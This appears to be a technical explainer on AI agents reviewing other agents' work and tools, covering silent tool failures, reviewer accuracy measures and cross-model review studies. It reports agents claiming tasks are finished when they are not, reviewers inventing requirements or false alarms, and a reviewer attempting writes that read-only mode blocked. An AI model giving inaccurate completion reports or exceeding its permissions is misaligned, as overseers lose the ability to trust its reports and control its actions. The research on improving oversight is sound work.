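# Cross-checking between AI agents: finding faults in each other's tools, and what agent review misses

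## What one agent can check about another

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it reports that the task is finished. The tools may run commands, edit files, query a database or search the web. Developers now also use agents to check other agents. One agent (the writer) produces code or an analysis, and another (the reviewer) looks for mistakes in it. The reviewer can also report faults in the writer's tools and instructions.

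That second job exists because an agent is more than its model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts this as an equation, Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. "Setup" is a plainer word for the same thing. It covers the tools and their descriptions, the standing instructions, the memory that carries over between steps or sessions, and the permissions. (Permissions are narrower than they sound. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates them from sandboxing: the sandbox sets the limits of what the agent can do at all, and permissions set what it may do inside those limits without asking.)

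A model can perceive and change its environment, such as a file system or a billing database, only through its tools (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026). So the setup around the model, called its harness, has a large effect on results even when the model stays the same. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rewrites harnesses automatically, with an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across 15 model-benchmark pairings. For the same reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

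Each run leaves a trace, a record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. Reviewers often start with the trace, but the actual outcome may differ from what it shows. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message confirms the booking, even though the database may not contain a reservation.

### Why an agent misses faults in its own tools

A tool gap is a missing, faulty or misleadingly described tool that prevents the agent from doing or seeing something the task needs. Some tool gaps produce an error message, but the troublesome ones return something plausible. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response that is well formed and has a success status code but contains the wrong number. Incomplete results can also look plausible. In an example from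 *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent writes about "the records" as if it had all of them. A tool that works at first can also become faulty later. In *RITE* (2026), which deals with online shopping agents, a profile tool returns "local sports" during development and "blockchain" after an update.

To the agent, a wrong result of this sort looks like any other fact. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment with real files and databases, broke the tools in nine ways, and recorded 2,100 runs by four agents. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The researchers call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data on first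 contact and builds on it. Truncated data led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system refused permission to read the file. When they kept the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned, the difference remained (35.2% with misleading partial data, 16.0% with an explicit refusal), though it was slight for the smallest model.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separately measured whether agents notice a fault and what they do about it. Across six models, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the results in that 58.8% would have been flagged even without a fault.

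Telling the agent to be careful does not seem to help much. Kraishan added a prompt line asking for a check after every tool call, and in the one model family that received it, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues tried an instruction never to invent a value, which reduced wrong answers after explicit errors but not after truncated data (38% before, 40% after), presumably because an agent that has not noticed that half the data is missing has no reason to treat its answer as invented.

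Neither experiment used a current flagship model, and newer models may well notice more. But part of the problem is missing information, which a better model does not fix. If a tool returns half a table with no sign of the other half, the agent has only indirect clues that anything is missing. A second agent that reads only the trace has the same limit, so a reviewer needs another way to get the facts. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model monitor the first, but in 224 of 324 runs on truncated data it never intervened, because it started work only after an error and none occurred.

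### A billing example

In an invented case, a customer asks for a change to some billing code, and the request includes the sentence "Round the tax on invoices to the nearest cent." Agent A makes the change, then calls its test tool, which finds no tests and prints "no failures". This is true, since no test ran. Agent A reports the task as complete.

Agent B reviews the change. It has a plain command line but not A's test tool, so it runs the project's tests directly. Three fail because, since A's edit, the code adds tax to credit notes (records of refunds) instead of subtracting it. B now has evidence that the work is wrong. From A's trace, B can also see that A's test tool printed "no failures" for the same code.

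B misses another mistake. Both agents took the rounding sentence to mean that the code should round the tax on each line of the invoice and then add up the lines. The customer meant that the code should add up the tax first and round only the total. On an invoice with three lines that each carry 33.4 cents of tax, A's code charges 99 cents and the customer expects $1.00. None of the existing tests covers this case.

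Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a real release pipeline with the same fault as A's test tool. Its quality gate printed PASS on a run in which one part had carried out neither of its two checks and another had carried out only six of its eight. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so a check with no result added no violation, and the gate passed for roughly two weeks. The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. Jeon does not identify the system, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Other developers have met the problem too. The evaluator in *EnvPilot* (2026), a system in which an agent prepares software environments, has a written rule that a run fails if no tests are found.

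### Three kinds of finding

A perfect reviewer would have found three problems in the billing code, each of a different kind. The tax on credit notes is an error in the work. The test tool is a tool gap, which let the faulty line survive because A had no sign that anything was wrong. The rounding rule is a case of missing information, because a reviewer can't learn what the customer wanted by reading the code.

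Different kinds of fault can produce the same wrong output. The invoice could be one cent short because A understood the rule but put the rounding step in the wrong place, because A's file-reading tool cut off the specification just before the words "after adding up the lines", or because nobody ever wrote those words down. The code could be identical in all three cases, and the customer would see the same 99 cents, but the repairs differ. In the first case, correcting the code is enough. In the second, the file reader also needs fixing, or it will spoil the next task as well. In the third, someone has to ask the customer.

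Missing information is easy to overlook because the work often gets finished anyway. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) blurred or removed parts of 48 task descriptions and ran five models in four setups on every version. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints (what the agent may access, what it must leave alone) lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. The researchers scored the agents against rules that some versions had left vague or left out, so the drop in compliance doesn't measure carelessness, but it does show that a result can look finished and still have a lot wrong with it.

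Sometimes a test checks for a requirement that the task never stated. Anthropic reports from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, that a task could ask for a script without giving a file path while the tests looked for it at a particular path. An agent could then fail through no fault of its own.

Some papers use finer divisions. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, define the root cause as the first divergence from a correct run and assign it to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) has nine categories, which may overlap, and lets a case stay contested when, for example, two source systems have conflicting records of whether a shipment took place. The most important category on these longer lists for a reviewer to remember is its own checking equipment. *Engineering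 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out causes such as a broken dependency, stale test data or mismatched permissions before blaming the agent. B's three failing tests could in principle come from a library missing on B's side, in which case A's code is fine and B has raised a false alarm.

### Measuring a reviewer

To find out how good a reviewer is, someone has to test it on work whose faults they already know. In the invented counts below, Agent B and another reviewer, Agent C, each examine the same 100 code changes, 40 with a single error and 60 with none. Whenever an agent rejects a wrong change, it names the actual error.

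| Invented counts | Agent B | Agent C | Rejected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes rejected (of 40) | 28 | 20 | 18 |
| Correct changes rejected (of 60) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| All findings | 34 | 23 | 19 |

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. It is 28 of 40 (70%) for B and 20 of 40 (50%) for C. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real errors. It is 28 of 34 (82%) for B and 20 of 23 (87%) for C. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that a reviewer rejects. It is 10% for B and 5% for C.

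Recall or precision alone can be very misleading. When Raj and colleagues had a model look for defects in benchmark tasks, its first pass had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.05, which means that everything it flagged was a real defect but it missed nineteen out of every twenty defects.

Precision also depends on how much of the work is wrong. Suppose B then reviews 1,000 changes, of which only 50 are wrong, with the same recall and false-alarm rate as before. It finds 35 errors and rejects 95 correct changes, so its precision drops from 82% to 27%, although B is no worse at telling good work from bad.

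Youden's J does not have this problem:

J = share of wrong work rejected − share of correct work rejected

For B this gives 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and for C 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0 on average. Subtracting the 26.8% of reports about calls that had worked from Kraishan's figures leaves 32 points for plausible wrong values and 64.5 for explicit errors. J weighs a point of recall and a point of false alarms equally, but someone who ships billing code might reasonably prefer to tolerate more false alarms.

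The last measure, Jaccard overlap, compares two reviewers. It is the number of findings they share divided by the number of distinct findings they have between them. B and C share 19 findings and have 34 + 23 − 19 = 38 in total, so their overlap is 0.50. A low overlap may mean that the two catch different errors, or only that they raise different false alarms. The measure also leaves out errors that both reviewers missed, which for B and C is ten of the 40. The rounding rule in the billing example would be one of those.

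### The order of the work

Cross-checking follows a fairly fixed order: review the work, find a fault, diagnose it, report it, change the tool, and retest. In the billing case, B reviews A's change and finds three failing tests. B then has to work out why A's tool printed "no failures" for the same code, and report the fault to a person or agent who can fix it. They change the tool so that a run without tests no longer counts as a success, and A repeats the task with the repaired tool. Neither agent finds the misread rounding rule, so it is not reported or fixed.

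Published procedures differ mainly in what they add between the steps. Before anyone changes the setup, OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* turns feedback on the traces into tests that developers can rerun. Because a single failed run can be an accident, the system in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) first merges the diagnoses from many runs and looks for recurring flaws. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends reading the raw traces as well as the agents' comments on their tools, because what agents leave out of their feedback can matter more than what they include. Anthropic's engineers retested the tools on tasks they had not used to improve them, to check that the gains were not limited to the tasks used for tuning.

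## Choosing a reviewer and deciding what it sees

Before Agent B reviews the billing change, someone has to decide which model B runs on, whether B starts a new conversation or continues A's, and whether B gets the customer's request along with the code. They also have to decide whether one review is enough and whether B may edit the code or only comment on it. Researchers have tested all these choices, though mostly in small experiments and often with models that newer releases have replaced.

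### The same model or a different one

A different model has learned from different data, so it might catch mistakes that the writer's own model would repeat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction. Song ran 90 review sessions for each of ten combinations of reviewer and input, and a script matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

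The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Agent B, with its invented precision of 82% and recall of 70%, would have an F1 of 76%. The reviewers in the experiment did much worse. (The F1 values in the table are averages over sessions, so they differ a little from what the formula gives for the other two columns.)

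| Reviewer | Input | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Work only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
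| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Request and work | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in same conversation | Whole conversation | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude in a new session is not statistically significant. Only the second pass, which scored lowest, differs significantly from Claude's new-session review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better than Claude checking its own work in the same conversation, so using a different model doesn't help if that model is weaker.

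Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials, which the averages don't show. On code, Claude in a new session had an F1 of 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. Claude led because of its higher precision (46.9% against 35.6%), as GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%, and all six cross-model conditions beat all four same-model ones. Song did not test these differences for significance, and they could easily change in a repeat because each category had only ten pieces of work.

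The results also call for caution because Song worked alone and nobody checked the matching script by hand. The script credits a finding that gives the right line number even if it describes a different problem, and it counts a report of a real defect as a false alarm if Song didn't plant the defect. The Claude records are the weakest part of the data because they contain no raw model output. Song threw out one run after discovering that 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. The remaining Claude records may be fine, but outsiders can't verify them.

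The design also can't show whether a reviewer helps because it is a different model or because it is better at reviewing. If GPT-5.4 is simply a better reviewer than Opus 4.6, its results are no evidence that using a different model helps. One way to learn more is to have two models review both their own work and each other's, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues did in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool) write solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. A reviewer, which couldn't run anything, then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program. Hidden tests determined whether that program passed.

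| Writer | Passes without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Review by Claude raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it by 12.9. Claude's drafts did not improve with either reviewer, and review by GPT-5.5 made them worse (adjusted p = 0.046, barely significant). This pattern fits a difference in ability better than a benefit from mixing models, because mixing helped only when Claude, the stronger model, was the reviewer. Xiang and colleagues add that Claude spent 86 seconds on its first draft and GPT-5.5 spent 39, so Claude may already have caught most of the faults a reviewer could find. They tested only one pair of models on self-contained puzzles, and the results could differ for a billing system with many files.

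### A new session or the same conversation

If the model that wrote the work also reviews it, it can continue in the same conversation or start a new one with only the finished work. The case for a new conversation is fairly well documented. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The model objected when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer already contained "3", it stopped there without correcting the error.

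Tsui measures the gap like this:

blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers after its own error / share of right final answers after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that the models had the ability to correct these errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which rarely contain examples of someone stopping partway through an answer to fix it. Data generated by reasoning models contain many more such examples.

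Most of the errors in this experiment were ones that Tsui had inserted, some of them trivial, so it doesn't follow that a new session catches two thirds of what the writer missed. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct on their own, and showed them back as somebody else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a newer version of the test on nine models. They left a wrong claim in the model's own reasoning, or repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these outside labels significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from 0% to 87% on arithmetic. Final answers didn't improve, because the models had often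 worked out the right answer silently and ignored the earlier mistake. Silently ignoring a mistake hardly matters when a model is solving a problem, but it matters a lot when a model is reviewing, because nobody who could fix the mistake hears about it.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to actual code review. Models wrote patches for real software issues and rated the correctness of each patch from 0 to 10. The ratings were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings given in the same conversation were higher mostly for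 broken patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch had little effect, and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably help.

Song's comparison shows a much smaller benefit, 28.6% against 27.1%, which could be chance. It also changed two things at once, because only the reviewer in the old conversation saw the original request. A new session is still the sensible default when the same model reviews, because there is decent evidence that it helps and little reason to expect harm.

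A new session still uses the same model, however. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), a theoretical preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, calls separating the contexts an engineering heuristic that does not guarantee the reviewer's errors will be independent of the writer's. If Agent A's model tends to read "round the tax on invoices" as an instruction to round the tax on each line, a fresh copy of the model probably will too.

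### The request, and what else to hand over

In Song's table, a little oddly, withholding the original request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. This may be because a reviewer without a list of requirements to tick off has to look at the work itself. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings.

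The experiment also favoured reviewers who hadn't seen the request, because an error planted in a finished tutorial usually leaves a contradiction or a wrong fact that a careful reader can spot. A misread request leaves no such trace, so if the customer had written "round only the invoice total", code that rounds each line would still look tidy, and a reviewer would need that sentence to see the problem. The reviewer should therefore normally see the request in the customer's own words, because a summary by the writer would repeat the writer's misreading.

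The drawback is that reviewers tend to add requirements to the request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code. They include requirements nobody had stated, complaints about speed where speed was not a requirement, and worries about numerical precision and rounding with no basis in the task. A reviewer of billing code could raise many worries of the last kind. It seems reasonable to ask the reviewer to quote the sentence of the request that the code violates, so that whoever reads the review can quickly dismiss invented requirements.

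Another choice is which tools to give the reviewer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave their reviewers the full issue text, the code repository, and a command line for writing and running their own tests. The prompt allowed them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. All reviewed the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Every patch passed the benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards.

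| Share of wrong patches accepted | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, though for Sonnet the difference could be chance. At every setting, reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. That figure may understate how well they did, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may never have asked for the behaviour that the failing test checks. As with Terminal-Bench, a reviewer can't reasonably enforce a rule that exists only in the tests. Without those 32 patches, the researchers could no longer confirm that high effort beats low.

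Better evidence would help more than extra effort. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) compares three ways to improve the review of coding agents' work: using different reviewers, adding votes, and changing the evidence. Only changing the evidence consistently improved the overall result. When reviewers received the results of the benchmark's official tests, five out of six caught more bad work and rejected good work less often, and two models judged all 122 runs correctly. This is an upper limit rather than a practical method, since anyone who has the official tests hardly needs a reviewer. But ordinary test results are often available and worth passing on. Unchecked automatic warnings could distract the reviewers, so they are better left out.

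In the billing case, B should get the request, the code change and real test output. A's explanation of why the change is correct can wait until B has reached its own verdict.

### One review or several

Asking the same reviewer to look again in the same conversation is the easiest way to get a second review, but it appears to do harm. Song told Claude that it might have missed something and asked it to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned. The second review had lower precision and recall than the first. In an earlier experiment, Song (2026, *More Rounds, More Noise*) found that extra rounds raised recall by 8 points but produced 62% more false alarms, so F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303 even when reviewer and writer could exchange questions and answers. Song attributes this to reviewers inventing errors when they are asked for more and have no real ones left to report. Reviewers who saw the earlier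 exchange also began to criticise the conversation instead of the work.

Repeated approval is also weak evidence that the work is right. Brilliant shows mathematically that if the same weaknesses shape both the work and every later check, more rounds add no independent evidence. Brilliant does not claim that this condition holds for any particular model.

Two separate reviews find more errors when they come from different models than when they come from the same one. In Song's main comparison, one fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Both reviewers in the mixed pair found 35 of the 85 errors (41%). These totals are the highest for each type of pair. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between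 30.0% and 42.7%.

Much of the mixed pair's gain may come from including GPT-5.4 rather than from variety. Song also tried two reviews by GPT-5.4, and on the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair. The difference is not significant. Models from different developers also miss many of the same errors, which limits how much any mixture can add. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

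All of those figures are for recall, and each extra reviewer also adds false alarms. Song's cross-model reviewers produced 771 findings that matched a planted error and 1,988 that did not. Some of the 1,988 may be real defects that predate the planted errors. Others came from gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, as when one insisted that a tool mentioned in a tutorial did not exist. Someone has to read all of them, and the severity labels help only modestly, because the reviewers marked 55% of the unmatched findings as major or critical, compared with 70% of the matched ones.

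A team can give each reviewing agent a different speciality. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, compared Hydra Reviewer, a system of 18 agents that each examine one aspect of code quality, with a single agent whose prompt merged all 18 sets of instructions. On 328 changes to Java code, a model judged 55.8% of the single agent's reviews fully accurate, compared with 48.6% of Hydra Reviewer's. The single agent used 1,610 tokens (the short chunks of text by which providers charge) per review, and Hydra Reviewer used 47,222, about 29 times as many.

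Li and colleagues also built a second pair of systems whose agents could call analysis tools, with more mixed results. A larger share of the multi-agent version's reviews were fully accurate (74.9% against 63.6%), but a smaller share asked for a change to the code (79.6% against 97.8%), and it used almost ten times as many tokens. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the judges scored the quality of the comments without counting the errors that the reviews missed. The study is a decent argument against dividing one model into many roles by default, but it doesn't cover teams of different models.

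### Comments only, or permission to rewrite

In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer always returned a complete program. It was prompted to return the original if that was correct, but it had no separate step for deciding whether to intervene, and it sometimes replaced working code. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct solution by Claude with a redesign that failed. In another, it deleted an edge-case check from its own earlier draft. The helpful reviews that the researchers read tended to keep the draft's structure and fix one thing.

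Whether such a review pays off depends on how good the drafts already are. Let p be the share of drafts that pass before the review, f the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and r the share of passing drafts that it breaks. After the review, the share that passes is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Subtracting p gives the change, (1 − p)f − pr. The review helps when (1 − p)f is greater than pr, which is the same as

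p < f / (f + r)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If more drafts than that already pass, the reviewer breaks more than it fixes. These are the values from the counts in the experiment:

| Writer, then reviewer | p | Fixed | Broken | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, then Claude | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 89.8% |
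| Claude, then GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 71.0% |
| Claude, then Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |

For Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, f is 26/33 = 0.788 and r is 5/83 = 0.060, so the break-even point is 0.788/0.848, or 92.9%. GPT-5.5's drafts were far below that, and the review gained 21 passes. For GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude, f is 0.300 and r is 0.123, so the break-even point is 71.0%. Claude's drafts were well above that, and the review lost 10 passes.

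The break-even point depends on both the writer and the reviewer. Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failing drafts but only 30% of its own, presumably because the errors left in its own drafts were harder to see. (There were only ten of those, so one more fix would have moved the 30% figure by ten points.) If the writer's model changes, someone has to measure again what share of failing drafts the reviewer fixes and what share of working drafts it breaks. The better the writer, the fewer working drafts a reviewer can break without making the overall results worse. When 95% of drafts are right, a reviewer that fixes 80% of the failures improves the results only if it breaks fewer than 4.2% of the working drafts.

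In the formula, breaking a working draft counts as much as leaving a failing one unfixed. If breaking a working draft is c times as bad, the break-even point becomes f/(f + cr). With c = 3, the break-even point for Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 drops from 92.9% to 81%.

You can't tell a model's r from its ordinary test scores. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, that each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had 786 right. Haiku corrected 98 wrong answers and spoiled 122 right ones, which left 762 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected nearly as many, 93, but spoiled only 66, which left 813. Haiku's break-even point is 75% and GPT-5.4-mini's is 84%, and the drafts' accuracy, 78.6%, was between them.

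Finding out which reviewer is better requires some verified answers. Bui and Mai point out that two reviewers who give the same answer to a question must get the same score on it, so only the disagreements need checking, and the checking can stop once nobody could overtake the leader. On 48 reports about electricity demand in Singapore, five verified answers were enough to prove that two options were tied. The researchers then verified all 48 and found that each option was right on only eight. Checking only the disagreements can therefore identify the better reviewer without showing that both are usually wrong.

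Letting the reviewer only comment should lower r, because the writer can reject bad suggestions, but it may also lower f, if the writer rejects good ones. Xiang and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown how many of the 13 broken programs it would have saved. They suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene, and keep the writer's structure when in doubt. If the reviewer does rewrite, it is sensible to keep the original and run the tests on both versions.

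A comments-only rule is also safer if the reviewer's tools enforce it. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) asked two reviewers to write to ten disposable code repositories. Claude Code had no writing tools in that configuration. Codex tried to write in all five of its trials, but its read-only mode blocked every attempt. None of the repositories changed.

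### What a review costs

Xiang and colleagues recorded the cost of each combination. A GPT-5.5 draft cost $0.19 and took 39 seconds. Adding a review by Claude raised the total to $0.44 and 112 seconds, or roughly $1.40 for each additional passing program. With GPT-5.5 reviewing its own drafts, the total was $0.31 and 68 seconds, or about $0.95 per additional pass. But Claude writing alone cost $0.23, took 86 seconds and passed more often than GPT-5.5 did with any reviewer. Anyone who can choose the writing model should probably pay for a better one before paying for a reviewer.

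In the Django experiment, a review cost on average about 9 cents with Opus 5.5, 3 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and half a cent with Haiku 5.5. With Opus, medium effort cost 20% less than high effort, and Shen and colleagues found that it caught wrong patches nearly as well.

False alarms will probably cost more than the model calls, because a person or another agent has to investigate each one. Across all models and effort levels combined, the reviewers in that experiment rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (9%). The researchers estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, about 167 would be wrong, and a reviewer with those rejection rates would reject 69 of them along with 71 correct ones. About half of its rejections would be false alarms, and it would miss 98 wrong patches.

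Many reviews also turn up nothing useful. Xu and Chen ran a pilot of 20 completed tasks in which Claude reviewed Codex or the reverse, and a separate Claude model judged whether each review contained a finding that mattered. Eight did, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Two of Claude's ten reviews of Codex had such a finding, as did six of Codex's ten reviews of Claude, but the tasks differed between the two directions, so these counts don't show which model reviews better. The other twelve reviews used up part of a subscription without any useful result, and nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which reviews to skip. Xu and Chen have begun testing whether a small model can predict this but have not reported a result.

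### Confirming that a review took place

An empty list of findings can mean that the work is fine or that the review failed. In Song's study, fourteen of the cross-model sessions had timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output, and the scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing. Correcting this raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 30.9% to 32.3%, a gain about as large as the difference between Claude's new session and its old conversation.

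Xu and Chen went looking for such failures in their own review software by feeding it simulated reviewers that misbehaved in specific ways. They reproduced or discovered three routes by which a failed review had counted as a completed one:

- The reviewer received only part of its input and replied with a clean verdict anyway. The old software accepted this even when just 1% of the text had arrived.
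- Someone cancelled the review while the software was waiting for the reviewer's process to shut down.
- The reviewer's process ended with an error code after it had already printed a well-formed verdict.

They fixed all three, but the last one was found only after they had started collecting data for their next study. They had not recorded the error codes, so they could not tell which reviews it had affected. They set aside the 25 observations they had formally recorded and started over.

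A review should therefore count only if the whole input arrived, the process ended normally and on time, and the output contains a usable verdict. Any other result is a failed review and should block the release, just as "unable to determine" does in the pipeline that Jeon repaired. The software should save the exit code and the model's name for every attempt. Passing these checks does not prove that the reviewer examined the code carefully. A simple way to test that would be to occasionally slip in a change with a known error and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

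## Finding a fault in another agent's tools and tracing its cause

Agent B discovered the fault in A's test tool more or less by accident, when it ran the billing project's tests from its own command line. A team that wants to find such faults on purpose can read traces, have an agent try out each tool, let working agents file complaints, or compare the answers of agents that have different tools. Each method misses faults that another would catch. Once a fault is found, someone still has to work out its cause, which often lies many steps before anything looks wrong.

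### Reading traces

Some faults in a tool show up as patterns in the traces. According to Anthropic, many redundant calls can mean that a tool returns too little at a time, and many errors about invalid parameters can mean that its description is unclear. Other patterns appear only across many traces. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, its engineers found that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Any one of these queries looks sensible on its own. The engineers fixed this by improving the tool's description.

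Empty results are harder to interpret because a search can return nothing when there is nothing to find or when the search is broken, and the trace can look the same in both cases. The reader has to repeat the search another way to find out which happened.

Successful runs are worth reading too, because an agent that meets a broken tool often works around it. mabl, which sells software for testing web applications, has one agent that writes tests and another that reviews the recorded sessions and gives each a quality score. The most expensive defect it found was in a session that scored 95 out of 100, because the writing agent had worked around the defect so well. mabl now ignores the score when deciding what to fix first, and looks at how many sessions share a symptom and how much effort the agents wasted.

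Repeated calls may also have little to do with why a task fails. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built a monitor that steps in when a coding agent repeats a failed call or persists with a failing approach. In one run, the agent issued the same search three times, received a reminder, and moved on to running tests. The researchers compared four kinds of assistance with none, in 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks. After a justified intervention about a longer detour, the agents made a real change of course between 61.6% and 90.9% of the time, but they fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. In those tasks, the repetition seems to have been mostly a symptom of some other difficulty.

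The main limit of this method is that a trace contains only what the tools returned. A's trace contains the words "no failures" and nothing that contradicts them. A reader who knows that the project has tests might wonder why they finished so quickly, but a reader who doesn't know would accept the result.

### Trying the tool many times

A more active method is to have an agent use a tool again and again until something goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent that did this in June 2025 with tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools). The procedure went like this:

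1. The engineers gave the agent a flawed tool.
2. The agent tried to use it, dozens of times, and came across bugs and details that the description left out.
3. It rewrote the description so that other agents would avoid the same failures.
4. Later agents worked with the new description and finished their tasks in 40% less time.

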